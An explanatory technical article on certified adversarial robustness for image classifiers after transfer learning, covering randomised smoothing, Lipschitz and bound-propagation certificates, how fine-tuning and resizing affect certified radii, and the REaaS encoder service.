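# Certified adversarial robustness after transfer learning: provable radii for fine-tuned models

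## What is a certified radius, and how does randomised smoothing compute one?

Certified adversarial robustness is the study of how to prove that small changes to an input cannot change a machine learning model's answer. The model is usually an image classifier. For a given photograph, a certification method computes a number called the certified radius and proves that no alteration smaller than this radius can change the label the classifier assigns. Researchers first developed these methods for models trained from scratch for a single task. Many models are now made by adapting a large general-purpose network that another organisation has trained, a step called transfer learning. This step produces a new model, and it is not obvious what anyone can prove about it or how much computation the proof would take.

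### Attacks and proofs

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a model err. In images it is often too faint to see. Finding one is not hard, since the attacker can run much the same gradient descent that trained the model, adjusting the pixels instead of the weights.

The natural way to test a defence is to attack it, and adversarial training does best on that test. It generates perturbed examples during training and teaches the model to classify them correctly. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) still ranks it first among defences without a proof. But a failed attack shows only that the defence withstood that attack, and many defences looked good until somebody attacked them harder. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that researchers evaded all ten detection methods in one early study, got around seven of nine defences that the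 machine learning conference ICLR accepted in 2018, and later broke all thirteen in a set from 2018 to 2020.

A certified defence puts a theorem in place of the search for attacks. For a classifier G and an input x, the theorem has the form

G(x + δ) = G(x) for every δ with ‖δ‖₂ < R,

where δ is the perturbation and R is the certified radius. The ℓ2 norm ‖δ‖₂ is ordinary Euclidean length: square the change in every pixel value, add the squares up and take the root. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a perturbation of length 1 could take a single value from one end of the scale to the other, or shift a thousand values by about 8/255 each. How the attacker finds δ makes no difference.

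The theorem does not guarantee that G(x) is the correct label. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that an input an attacker has already altered can have a valid certificate for the wrong label. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, the radii that smoothing certifies are also typically smaller than a perturbation that a person would fail to notice.

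### The encoder, the head and three ways to adapt them

After transfer, a classifier has two parts. The encoder, φ, is the pre-trained part, and it turns an input into a feature vector, a list of numbers that summarises the content. The head, h, is a small classifier that turns the feature vector into a label for the new task. Together they make up the base classifier

F(x) = h(φ(x)).

*REaaS* (Qu, Jia and Gong, 2023) describes the two common ways to obtain an encoder. One is to train an ordinary classifier on a large labelled dataset and remove its output layer. The other is self-supervised learning, which needs no labels. For example, the encoder learns to give similar vectors to two altered copies of the same image and dissimilar vectors to copies of different images.

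The least compute-intensive way to adapt the result is frozen-feature transfer, which trains only the head and keeps the encoder's weights fixed. It is also the only option for a customer who uses the encoder through a cloud service without access to its weights. Full fine-tuning continues training all the weights, including φ, on data from the new task. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains only a small set of added or selected weights. The choice of method determines how much of the original φ remains in the finished F, and so whether a certificate from before the adaptation still applies.

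### Smoothing a classifier with noise

Randomised smoothing takes any base classifier F and builds a second classifier, G, from it. To classify x, add Gaussian noise to every pixel, let F label the noisy copy, repeat this many times, and return the label that comes up most often. Formally,

G(x) = the class c for which P(F(x + ε) = c) is largest, with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I).

The noise level σ is the standard deviation of the noise and is the same for every input. The certificate applies to G, which is a different classifier from F and may disagree with it.

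Two earlier groups had already proved that G resists small perturbations, but the radii in their theorems were smaller than necessary. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the exact expression. Let p_A be the probability that F gives a noisy copy of x the most common label, A, and let p_B be the probability of the runner-up. Then G returns A for every perturbation shorter than

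R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ (a capital letter, unrelated to the encoder φ) is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Its inverse Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations, so that 0.5 becomes 0, 0.84 becomes about 1 and 0.977 becomes about 2. The runner-up can never have more than 1 − p_A. Putting that worst value in for p_B gives the one-sided form, which is the one that people compute in practice:

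R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

The argument for two classes is short. Fix a perturbation δ. The noisy copies of x form a Gaussian cloud around x, and the noisy copies of x + δ form an identical cloud, shifted by δ. The only known fact about F is that it gives label A to a share p_A of the first cloud. What share of the second cloud must then also get label A? The worst F would place its A-labels on points that are common in the first cloud and rare in the second. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result about statistical tests from 1933, identifies that worst case: rank all points by the ratio of the second density to the first, and give label A to the points with the lowest ratio until the share p_A runs out. For two Gaussians of the same width the ratio depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ. So the worst possible classifier is a flat cut through the space at right angles to δ, and it gives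 label A to a share

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

of the second cloud. This is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A), and as long as it is above one half, G still answers A.

The argument holds for any F, whatever its architecture, size or training history. F could be a residual network, a Transformer, a commercial service that returns bare labels, or a new head on a borrowed encoder. Adaptation affects the certified radius only through p_A. Because the theorem covers every F, it has to allow for the worst one. Cohen and colleagues showed that no larger radius can be certified from p_A and p_B alone, because the smoothed prediction for the flat cut changes just beyond R. For a particular network, the true safe distance may be much larger. They also constructed an F whose smoothed version predicts the same class everywhere, although the theorem certifies only a very small region around one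 chosen input.

### Counting votes

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a deep network, so the method estimates it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues use the following procedure for one input x.

1. Draw a small number of noisy copies of x (they used 100), run them through F, and take the most frequent label as the candidate for A.
2. Draw a much larger number n of fresh noisy copies (they used 100,000) and count how many receive the candidate label. The copies have to be fresh, since the votes that picked the winner would flatter it.
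3. Convert the count into a lower confidence bound on p_A with the Clopper–Pearson method, an exact method for counts of successes and failures. With probability at least 1 − α, the bound does not exceed the true p_A.
4. If the bound is one half or less, abstain. Otherwise return the label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound).

The last step uses the one-sided form, which treats all votes against A as votes for a single rival. This reduces the certified radius only slightly, because in their experiments most of the remaining votes tended to go to one runner-up.

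The error rate α, set to 0.001 in most experiments, is an upper bound on the probability of returning a false certificate. This probability depends on the random noise samples and not on the attacker, because if the bound in step 3 is valid, the guarantee covers every δ inside the radius at once. Over a test set of 10,000 images, α = 0.001 allows up to ten false certificates on average. Cohen and colleagues therefore call their scores approximate, though they found the correction negligible at such a small α.

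Suppose now that σ = 0.25 and n = 100,000, and that 99,000 of the noisy copies get the same label. The raw share is 0.99 and the lower confidence bound is about 0.989. Since Φ⁻¹(0.989) is about 2.29, the radius is 0.25 × 2.29, or about 0.57. Other counts, worked out in the same way, give these radii:

| Votes for the top label, of 100,000 | Lower bound on p_A | Certified radius at σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
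| 60,000 | 0.595 | 0.06 |
| 90,000 | 0.897 | 0.32 |
| 99,000 | 0.989 | 0.57 |
| 99,900 | 0.9987 | 0.75 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 0.95 |

A comfortable majority certifies only a small radius, and most of the radius comes from the last few per cent of the votes. The bottom row shows the largest radius that can be certified with these settings. Even if F gives the same label to every input, so that the true radius is infinite, n unanimous votes support a lower bound of only α^(1/n), which limits the radius to σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)), or about 3.8σ here. Increasing the number of votes from 100,000 to a million would raise this limit only from 0.95 to about 1.09. More noise raises it in proportion, but F then has to recognise noisier images. Higher resolution helps somewhat, since a large image stays recognisable at a noise level that makes a small one unrecognisable.

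Certification is also slow. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds for each small image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of ten kinds of object, and 110 seconds for each full-resolution image from ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. Prediction without certification needs far fewer votes. With 100 noisy copies, it took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image, and the procedure abstained on 12 per cent of the images. The protection has a small gap because the theorem applies to the ideal G, with its infinitely many votes. An attacker who stays inside the certified radius can still push the vote so close to even that a procedure with a finite sample often abstains.

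### Scoring a whole test set

Each input has its own radius, so methods are usually compared by certified accuracy at r, the share of test inputs that G classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. At r = 0 this equals the smoothed classifier's clean accuracy, which is its accuracy on unperturbed inputs. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues report 77 per cent at radius 0, 61 per cent at 0.25, 42 per cent at 0.5, 25 per cent at 0.75 and zero at 1.0. The last figure is zero because a radius of 1.0 exceeds the ceiling of 0.95. With σ = 0.5 they could still certify 22 per cent at radius 1.0, but clean accuracy fell to 66 per cent. Published tables often give the result for the best σ at each radius, so one row may describe several classifiers.

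The other summary is the average certified radius, which is the mean of R over the test inputs, with misclassified inputs counted as zero. For example, if three of four images are classified correctly with radii 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2, and the fourth is misclassified, certified accuracy at 0.25 is 50 per cent and the average certified radius is 0.35. The average equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against r, so a few very large radii can make up for many small ones.

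Both measures require a correct label, because a classifier can be certified on every input and still be useless. Cullen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that assigns the same class a probability of 0.75 whatever the input.

### Why an ordinary model earns almost no radius

The theorem holds for any F, but an F trained only on clean images gives poor certificates. In high dimensions, Gaussian noise almost never lands near its centre. For a 224 by 224 colour image and σ = 0.25, the noise has a typical length of about 97, while the radii being certified are below 1. Noisy images therefore lie far from the training data, and F was not trained to label them. Its votes are split among classes, so p_A is low, and R is close to zero or the procedure abstains.

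In *Denoised Smoothing* (2020), Salman, Sun and colleagues measured this on ImageNet by smoothing a standard ResNet-50, a widely used image network, without changing it further. At the best noise level for a radius of 0.5, the smoothed classifier had 12 per cent clean accuracy and 4 per cent certified accuracy. Cohen and colleagues had trained the same architecture on images with added Gaussian noise and reached 67 per cent clean accuracy and 49 per cent certified accuracy.

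Transfer on clean data does not help. In *Exploring Transferability for Randomized Smoothing* (2023), Qiu, Zhang and colleagues pre-trained a network on clean ImageNet images and adapted it to clean CIFAR-10 images. The base classifier's clean accuracy was 97.8 per cent after full fine-tuning and 94.3 per cent with frozen features. After smoothing, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.25 was 10.1 per cent in both cases. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so a classifier that always gave the same answer would score 10 per cent. F probably gave nearly all noisy images the same label. If so, some of the radii may have been large even though the labels they certified were wrong.

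An adapted model must therefore tolerate noise for smoothing to be useful, but retraining a large encoder on noisy images would require much of the computation that transfer learning is meant to avoid.

### Certificates without sampling

Smoothing gives a probabilistic certificate, which is false with probability at most α. Other methods analyse F itself and give deterministic certificates, which have no error rate. Qu and colleagues note that smoothing often yields larger radii than deterministic methods, which usually need access to the network's weights. That requirement matters for transfer learning because the owner of a new head may not have the encoder's weights.

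One deterministic way to certify a radius uses a function's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the function can magnify a change in its input. Suppose the network's score for its chosen class exceeds the score for a rival by a margin m, and the difference between the two scores has Lipschitz constant L. A perturbation of length r can reduce the margin by at most Lr, so the rival cannot win while r < m/L, and the smallest value of m/L over all rivals is the certified radius. The constant of a composition is at most the product of the constants of its parts (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*), so multiplying the constants of a deep network's layers gives an upper bound on L. This bound can be very loose. Twenty layers with a constant of 2 each give a bound of about a million, even if no real input meets the worst case in every layer. The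 usual remedy is to build the network from layers designed to have a constant of 1. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this approach to two billion parameters and certified 22.4 per cent of ImageNet images at radius 1, with a clean accuracy of 41.0 per cent for the network itself. The smoothed ResNet-50 of 2019 had reached 37 per cent at that radius, on a sample of 500 images and with α = 0.001. Smoothing is also a Lipschitz method. As Cohen and colleagues note, others showed soon afterwards that Φ⁻¹ of the smoothed probability of any class has Lipschitz constant at most 1/σ, whatever F may be. Dividing the margin Φ⁻¹(p_A) by 1/σ gives the one-sided radius again.

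Bound propagation, the other deterministic route, computes guaranteed output ranges layer by layer for all inputs within a given distance of x. CROWN, the method Qu and colleagues use, bounds each output score above and below with linear functions. The certified radius is the largest r for which the lower bound on the predicted class's score exceeds the upper bound on every other class's score. Each nonlinear layer loosens these bounds, and the effect grows with the size of the region. A later tool, α,β-CROWN, therefore first bounds the output over a whole box of inputs and, if the result is inconclusive, splits the box and bounds the pieces separately, processing tens of thousands at once on a graphics processor, according to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026). The tool handles convolutional, residual and Transformer networks, according to *The 7th International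 Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), but its bounds may not stay useful as networks grow. Cullen and colleagues judge the time and memory such methods need to be infeasible for complex models and high-dimensional inputs. This usually describes a large pre-trained encoder, though the head on top of it may be a single linear layer.

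## What does a radius mean once a model has been fine-tuned?

A certificate, whichever method produces it, guarantees that G(x + δ) = G(x) for one particular classifier G and one particular input x. Fine-tuning changes the weights and so produces a different function. The old model's certificates remain true, but they do not apply to the new model. This is clearest when the model is given a new head, because the old certificates then concern labels that the new model cannot return.

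Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2023) warn in *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* that a network's original guarantees may not hold even if engineers only compress it after training, by rounding the weights or deleting the least important ones. They show how to carry over a reduced radius when the change is small enough. Otherwise, the owner has to certify the network again from scratch. Certifying 500 ImageNet images takes about 15 hours at the 110 seconds per image that Cohen and colleagues needed.

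### A valid proof can have a tiny radius

The smoothing theorem holds for any F, so it also covers a fine-tuned network. *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024), which applies parameter-efficient fine-tuning to vision Transformers, relies on this. A fresh count of the fine-tuned network's votes under noise gives a new radius that is valid with the usual error rate α, even if the fine-tuning went badly.

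Fine-tuning can reduce the size of the radius. Suppose that 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies of an input got the same label before fine-tuning and only 60,000 do afterwards. At σ = 0.25 the radius falls from 0.57 to 0.06, though both proofs are sound. In experiments by Qu and colleagues, the radius depended on how the encoder was pre-trained. They trained heads for SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, on three frozen encoders and certified the results by smoothing. The average certified radius was 0.011 with a standard self-supervised encoder, 0.014 with one pre-trained on adversarial examples, and 0.275 with one whose pre-training penalised a large Lipschitz bound. All three sets of certificates were valid, but the first two were of little use because their radii were so small.

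A certificate computed before fine-tuning no longer applies afterwards, but a new one can always be computed, so it is more useful to ask how large the new radius will be than whether fine-tuning "preserves" the old one. The same is true of deterministic methods, as long as the calculation uses the new weights. This matters for networks built from layers with a Lipschitz constant of 1, because ordinary gradient steps can push a layer's constant above 1, and radii computed with the old value of L are then invalid.

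### One encoder, two tasks

The radius also depends on what the new task asks the encoder to distinguish. Take an encoder simple enough to work out by hand, which reduces an image to two numbers:

φ(x) = (u·x, v·x),

where u and v are two perpendicular patterns of length 1. Noise of level σ on the pixels then becomes noise of level σ on each of the two numbers.

The source task is to tell birds from lorries. A typical bird has the features (−1, 0) and a typical lorry (1, 0), so the head can classify by the sign of the first feature alone. With σ = 0.5, a noisy copy of the typical bird stays on the correct side with probability Φ(1/0.5) = Φ(2), or 0.977. The typical bird's radius is therefore 0.5 × 2 = 1.

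The target task is to tell willow warblers from chiffchaffs, two small birds that look nearly alike. The source task did not require separating them, and the encoder places a typical willow warbler at (−1, 0.05) and a typical chiffchaff at (−1, −0.05). The new head checks the sign of the second number. A noisy copy stays on the correct side with probability Φ(0.05/0.5) = Φ(0.1), or 0.54, so the radius is 0.05. This is twenty times smaller than the radius on the source task, with the same encoder and the same noise.

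The radius of 0.05 is the true distance to the boundary, so a better certification method would not increase it. Cohen and colleagues proved that smoothing a two-class linear classifier recovers this distance exactly. A better head would not help much either, because a perturbation of length 0.1 turns the features of the typical willow warbler into those of the typical chiffchaff. Their two radii therefore cannot add up to more than 0.1 for any h, and exceeding that limit requires changing φ.

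Qiu and colleagues took one encoder, pre-trained on a mixture of clean and noisy images, and adapted it to two datasets with a single pass over clean images. At radius 0.25, certified accuracy was 66.7 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 41.9 per cent on CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes, some as similar as maples, oaks and willows, which probably explains part of the gap. The smoothed classifier's clean accuracy also fell, from 81.3 per cent on CIFAR-10 to 54.6 per cent on CIFAR-100. Of the images it classified correctly, it could certify 82 per cent at that radius on CIFAR-10 and 77 per cent on CIFAR-100. Most of the drop in certified accuracy therefore came from wrong labels under noise, and little came from small radii on correctly labelled images.

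### Stable, correct, accurate, robust

When the warbler classifier is described as "certified at radius 0.5", the theorem proves only that its answer on a photograph is stable. Someone who hears the description may wrongly take it to mean that the answer is correct, that the classifier has a certain score on a test set, or that it will be robust in use.

Whether a prediction is correct depends on facts outside the theorem. A classifier whose only classes are willow warbler and chiffchaff must assign a photograph of a robin to one of them, and the radius may be large. Cullen and colleagues note that if an attacker has already altered a photograph, the nearest input with a different class could be the clean original.

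Stability is still useful when an input comes from an untrusted source. Suppose the received photograph has a certified radius R, and we know that an attacker can only make changes of length less than R. The original photograph then lies inside the certified region, and G gives it the same label. Any attack therefore left the label unchanged, so if the label is wrong, G would have made the same mistake on the original.

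Certified accuracy does take correctness into account, but it describes only the images in the test set. Each certificate can be false with probability up to α, and correcting for this lowers the figure only slightly. For a measured 49 per cent on 500 images with α = 0.001, a formula from Cohen and colleagues gives a lower bound of 48.0 per cent, with 99.9 per cent confidence.

The choice of those 500 images matters more. Treating them as a random sample gives a 95 per cent margin of about four percentage points either way, assuming that future photographs come from the same source as the test set. This is a strong assumption for an adapted model, whose target dataset may be small and come from one place. Future attacks may also differ from the kind the certificate covers. Cullen and colleagues point out that the usual certificates are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts, which can change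 nearly every pixel while leaving a picture looking much the same.

A new photograph can get its own certificate, since certification does not require the true label. But the certificates on a test set do not guarantee how often certification will succeed on new photographs, or how often the certified label will be right.

### The guarantee belongs to the vote

With smoothing, the guarantee covers the smoothed classifier G, not a single run of the fine-tuned network F on a clean image. Published figures can obscure this distinction. Qiu and colleagues report that their best single model "simultaneously" reached a clean accuracy of 98.0 per cent and a certified accuracy of 80.1 per cent at radius 0.25 on CIFAR-10. Both figures come from the same weights, but the 98.0 per cent belongs to the base classifier, which has no certificate. The smoothed classifier, which reached the 80.1 per cent,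 has a clean accuracy of 90.2 per cent. A user gets the guarantee only by running the vote instead of running the network once.

The noise level is also part of G, so the same weights smoothed at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 make three smoothed classifiers, each with its own labels and radii. F includes every step between the noisy image and the label. *Denoising Masked AutoEncoders Help Robust Classification* (2022) describes a common arrangement in which the base classifier consists of a denoiser, an encoder and an output layer. Replacing the denoiser therefore requires new certificates, just as retraining the output layer does.

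Lipschitz bounds and bound propagation avoid this complication when they certify F itself, since people normally run the network with one pass per input.

### Models that change while in use

A certificate assumes that the function stays fixed. F can still be random, because Cohen and colleagues state their theorem for any deterministic or random function. For example, F can be a network that switches off some of its units at random, as long as it chooses them independently and from the same distribution on every run.

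When a model keeps learning from its users, every update makes a new function. If an update happens during the vote count, the votes come from different functions and there is no single p_A to estimate. If a customer trains a head on a provider's cloud encoder and the provider replaces the encoder, every certificate is out of date, and the customer may not know it. The remedy is to freeze a version, certify it, and record which version each radius belongs to.

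Dependence on other inputs is easier to overlook. Batch normalisation, a common type of layer, rescales features by their mean and variance. Qiu and colleagues note that it computes these statistics across several inputs. Once the model is in service, the layer normally uses averages stored during training, so F is fixed. But a system can instead recompute the statistics from each incoming batch, which makes the label of one photograph depend on the others in its batch. An attacker who submits some of those others might then change the label without altering the photograph. The certificate would not apply, even though the perturbation δ would be zero.

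Such a system also invalidates the vote count. During certification, a batch may contain only noisy copies of one photograph, while in deployment it also contains other people's photographs. In that case, the 100,000 votes describe a function that is never deployed. The Clopper–Pearson bound also requires the votes to be independent, and they are not, because the copies in a batch affect one another's labels.

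### Resizing changes the unit of length

Transfer often changes the image size. *Denoising Masked AutoEncoders Help Robust Classification*, for example, enlarged the 32-pixel images of CIFAR-10 to 224 pixels to fit a Transformer pre-trained at that size. A radius can then mean a length on the original image or on the enlarged one.

Nearest-neighbour enlargement from 32 to 224 pixels copies each pixel into a block of 7 by 7. If an attacker changes one original value by some amount, 49 values in the enlarged image change by the same amount. The sum of the squares grows by a factor of 49, and the length by its square root:

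‖enlarged δ‖₂ = 7‖δ‖₂.

A radius of 0.5 on the enlarged image therefore guarantees a radius of only 0.5/7, or about 0.07, on the original. Bilinear enlargement, which blends neighbouring pixels, magnifies a perturbation by a factor of at most 7, so dividing by 7 gives a valid radius there too.

The radius needs converting only if the noise is added to the enlarged image, because σΦ⁻¹(p_A) is then a distance on that image. If the noise is added to the small original, the enlargement is the first step of F, and the formula already gives a distance on the original. With σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.977, the formula gives 0.5 in both cases, but the radius on the enlarged image corresponds to only 0.07 on the original.

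Noise added after enlargement is also much easier to tolerate. Each of the 49 copies of a pixel gets its own random error, so a network that averages them reduces the noise from 0.25 to 0.25/7, or about 0.036. When the noise is added before enlargement, all 49 copies have the same error and averaging removes none of it. Unless the radii are converted, a method that adds noise after enlargement can look far more robust than one that adds it before.

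In a related result, Cohen and colleagues prove that any smoothed classifier for small images can be turned into one for images twice as wide and twice as high, with the same predictions and twice the radius. The new classifier averages each square of four pixels and uses twice the noise. The larger radius is a real gain if the attacker has to alter a large photograph, but if the large image is only an enlargement of a small one, the gain disappears when the radius is converted back to the small image's scale.

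*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) describes an experiment that shrank CIFAR-10 images, added noise, and then repeated pixels to enlarge the images to the size the network expected. With images of 8 by 8 pixels and σ = 0.25, the classifier could not correctly certify the median test image. Qiu and colleagues avoided enlargement by shrinking ImageNet images to 32 pixels before pre-training.

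Other preprocessing has similar effects. Pre-trained networks commonly expect colours standardised by subtracting the dataset's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Dividing by a standard deviation of 0.25 makes a perturbation four times as long. In most of their experiments, Cohen and colleagues added the noise before standardisation, which they made the first layer of F, so the radius stayed in the original units. Changing the norm also requires converting the radius. For an image of d values, *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (2020) divides the radius by √d.

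### When the attacker knows the encoder

An attacker can download a public encoder and look for a perturbation that moves φ(x) a long way, without knowing anything about the head, then try it on a model that uses the encoder. This is a good reason to worry about transfer learning if the defence has no proof behind it and has only survived earlier attacks.

Publishing the encoder does not weaken a certificate, because the guarantee covers every δ within the certified radius, including any that an attacker could find with complete knowledge of φ, h and σ.

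Only the random noise should stay unpredictable. The voting procedure's error rate holds when the input is chosen before the noise is drawn. If a service reused the same published random numbers for every query, an attacker could search for a perturbation that works against those draws. The finite vote might then give a wrong answer inside the radius, even though the ideal G would still give the right one.

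Beyond the radius, knowledge of the encoder helps an attacker as much as it would without a certificate. One perturbation that badly distorts φ(x) might work against many models built on the same encoder. Cullen and colleagues add that the certificates themselves can guide an attack, because they show the attacker which region not to search. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. A certificate for the finished F also does not protect against an attacker who tampers with the adaptation data, because the tampering changes F before anyone certifies it.

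## Can a radius be worked out for a frozen encoder and a new classifier separately?

A radius can be worked out by analysing the encoder and classifier separately if someone can bound how far a small change to an image moves the encoder's features. Frozen-feature transfer uses the same encoder φ for every task, so it would be convenient to analyse φ once, or have its owner do so, and then analyse only the small classifier head for each task.

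### Dividing the head's radius by the encoder's constant

Take an image x with feature vector z = φ(x). Suppose the head keeps its label for every change to z shorter than R_F, and suppose the encoder's Lipschitz constant is at most L:

‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖₂ ≤ L‖δ‖₂ for every δ.

An attacker who changes the image by δ then moves the features by at most L‖δ‖₂. If ‖δ‖₂ is below R_F/L, this movement is below R_F and the label stays the same. The complete classifier therefore has the certified radius

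R = R_F/L.

R_F can come from any certification method, and for a linear head there is a simple formula. Such a head gives class j the score s_j = w_j·z + b_j, where w_j is a vector of weights and b_j a constant, and picks the class y with the highest score. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the lead of y over a rival j has Lipschitz constant ‖w_y − w_j‖₂ as a function of the features. Dividing each lead by its constant, as in the margin rule m/L for Lipschitz bounds, gives

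R_F = the smallest value of (s_y − s_j)/‖w_y − w_j‖₂ over all rivals j.

Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, proved that a linear head on a pre-trained encoder keeps its label whenever the features move by less than this amount. (They also bound the average loss under attack, but an average cannot certify a single image.)

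Suppose the score for y is 2 higher than one rival's, with a weight difference of norm 4, and 1 higher than another's, with a weight difference of norm 1. The distances to the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1, so R_F = 0.5. The rival with the lower score has the nearer boundary, so the formula needs the smallest ratio of gap to norm, not the smallest gap.

If the encoder has a global constant of 5, then R = 0.5/5 = 0.1. A global constant has to hold for every possible input, including pure static. Near this photograph the encoder may magnify changes by no more than a factor of 2, and this local bound would give R = 0.5/2 = 0.25. But the local bound has to hold for every perturbation up to length 0.25. If it has been proved only up to 0.2, the certified radius is 0.2.

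Neither R_F nor L means much by itself. Multiplying every feature by ten and dividing the head's weights by ten leaves the classifier unchanged but makes both R_F and L ten times larger. A large feature-space radius on one encoder may therefore guarantee less robustness to input changes than a small one on another.

### Where the encoder's constant comes from

The product of the layers' constants is the easiest bound on L to compute, but it is usually much too large for an ordinary deep network. *CARTL* (2021), a method for robust transfer learning, suggests constraining every layer's constant to 1 or less, but few public encoders come with such a constraint.

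A local bound can be much smaller, but it depends on the images, and a new task brings new images. Nern and colleagues took an encoder adversarially trained on ImageNet and used an attack to push its features as far as possible. The features moved by an average of 2.75 on Intel Image, a set of photographs, 15.7 on CIFAR-10, and 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing. Almost no test images from CIFAR-10 or Fashion-MNIST met the condition for a linear head, and accuracy under attack fell steeply. Nern and colleagues think the likely cause is the large difference between ImageNet and these low-resolution pictures. If so, an encoder's owner cannot expect its sensitivity on the source data to hold for a customer's images.

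These measurements are not certificates, because a stronger attack might move the features further. In the tests, the attack never changed the label when the condition held, and it also left the label unchanged for some images that did not meet the condition.

### A cloud service that converts radii

Qu and colleagues designed REaaS, short for "robust encoder as a service", for customers who use an encoder without seeing its weights. An ordinary encoder service only returns the feature vector for each image a customer sends, so the customer can't propagate bounds through the whole classifier. The customer can still use smoothing, but every noisy copy is a separate query, which adds up to 100,000 queries per test image in their main experiments. Training the head on noisy images takes another 25 queries per training image, one for each pass through the data.

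REaaS adds a service that converts a feature-space radius into a radius on the image. To certify a test image, the customer

1. sends x and receives φ(x);
2. certifies the head alone at φ(x), by any method, and obtains R_F;
3. sends x and R_F, and receives R.

If the customer chooses smoothing in step 2, the encoder runs once on the clean image, and the small head classifies many noisy copies of the resulting feature vector. The certified classifier G takes a vote over these copies, which may give a different label from a vote over noisy images. Because the vote is estimated from samples, the certificate can be wrong with probability up to α. If the customer uses CROWN on the head instead, the whole certificate is deterministic.

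In step 3 the provider has to find the largest r such that

‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖₂ < R_F for every δ with ‖δ‖₂ < r.

This avoids the circularity of a local Lipschitz constant L, where the radius depends on L and L depends on the radius within which it has to hold. But nobody can compute the largest feature movement exactly for a deep network, so the provider uses CROWN to compute an upper bound.

For a trial value of r, CROWN puts linear bounds on each feature, just as it does on a classifier's scores. The extreme values of a linear function over a ball have a closed form: its value at the centre, plus or minus r times the length of its vector of coefficients. This gives a lowest possible change l_i and a highest possible change u_i for every feature i. The movement of the whole feature vector is then at most

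B(r) = √(Σ max(l_i², u_i²)),

where the sum runs over all the features. With two features, for example, one might change by anything from −0.3 to 0.2 and the other by anything from −0.1 to 0.4. The larger sizes are 0.3 and 0.4, so B(r) = √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. The trial succeeds if R_F is greater than 0.5.

The provider finds a good r by binary search over the range from 0 to 10. Each round, the provider tries the midpoint, which becomes the new lower end if it succeeds and the new upper end if it fails. The search stops after 14 rounds, when the ends are at most 0.001 apart, and returns the lower end.

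The returned radius is always valid because the lower end starts at 0 and moves only to values of r that have passed the test B(r) < R_F. B(r) may overestimate how far the features move, so a value of r can fail the test even though the features would stay within R_F. The search then returns a smaller radius than necessary.

The conversion also handles customer images that are the wrong size for the encoder. The provider treats the resizing as an extra linear layer at the front and returns a radius in the customer's own pixels. Qu and colleagues tested this with CIFAR-10 images resized to 16, 32 and 64 pixels across, for an encoder that expects 32. The average certified radius under smoothing was 0.068, 0.153 and 0.305 respectively, roughly in proportion to the width.

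The method also works on text, but with a different kind of bound. The radius is then the number of words an attacker can replace with synonyms without changing the prediction. For an encoder trained on one set of film reviews and a head trained on another, the average radius was 2.5 words.

### Pre-training an encoder that magnifies less

The customer cannot retrain the encoder, so the provider has to make it insensitive to small changes in advance. Qu and colleagues do this with a penalty on spectral norms. The spectral norm of a linear layer is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a vector, in other words its Lipschitz constant. The usual activation function, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero and cannot stretch anything. For an encoder with linear layers T_1 to T_n, the product ‖T_1‖ₛ × … × ‖T_n‖ₛ of their spectral norms is therefore an upper bound on L. Pre-training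 minimises

the usual loss + λ × the product of the spectral norms,

with λ = 0.00075 by default. The usual loss comes from MoCo, a self-supervised method.

During training, the provider only estimates each spectral norm, by repeatedly applying the layer to a vector. An error in this estimate cannot invalidate a certificate, because the conversion service runs CROWN on the finished weights.

A low penalty does not guarantee large radii either. If MoCo compares features by the angle between them, as it commonly does, an encoder could lower the penalty simply by shrinking all its features. R_F would shrink with them, and R would not increase. Only the certified radii can show whether the penalty has done more than shrink the features.

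### What the experiments found

Qu and colleagues pre-trained encoders on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 100,000 small training images in 200 classes. They then trained heads with two hidden layers of 256 units each for CIFAR-10, SVHN (house numbers) and STL10 (another set of photographs in ten classes). RoCL, the adversarial alternative to MoCo, trains the encoder to give similar features to an image and to an attacked version of it. The table shows average certified radii under smoothing.

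| Target dataset | Whole classifier, MoCo encoder | Separate, MoCo encoder | Separate, RoCL encoder | Separate, spectral-norm encoder | Whole classifier, full access to weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.157 | 0.020 | 0.024 | 0.171 | 0.188 |
| SVHN | 0.226 | 0.011 | 0.014 | 0.275 | 0.302 |
| STL10 | 0.134 | 0.015 | 0.020 | 0.143 | 0.151 |

The spectral-norm penalty does more than shrink the features, because it raises the average radius on all three datasets with the rest of REaaS unchanged. On SVHN, with CROWN on the head, the average radius was 0.009 for MoCo, 0.015 for RoCL and 0.258 for the spectral-norm encoder. Under smoothing, an encoder with ordinary supervised pre-training reached 0.011, adversarial training raised this to 0.021, and the penalty raised it to 0.292.

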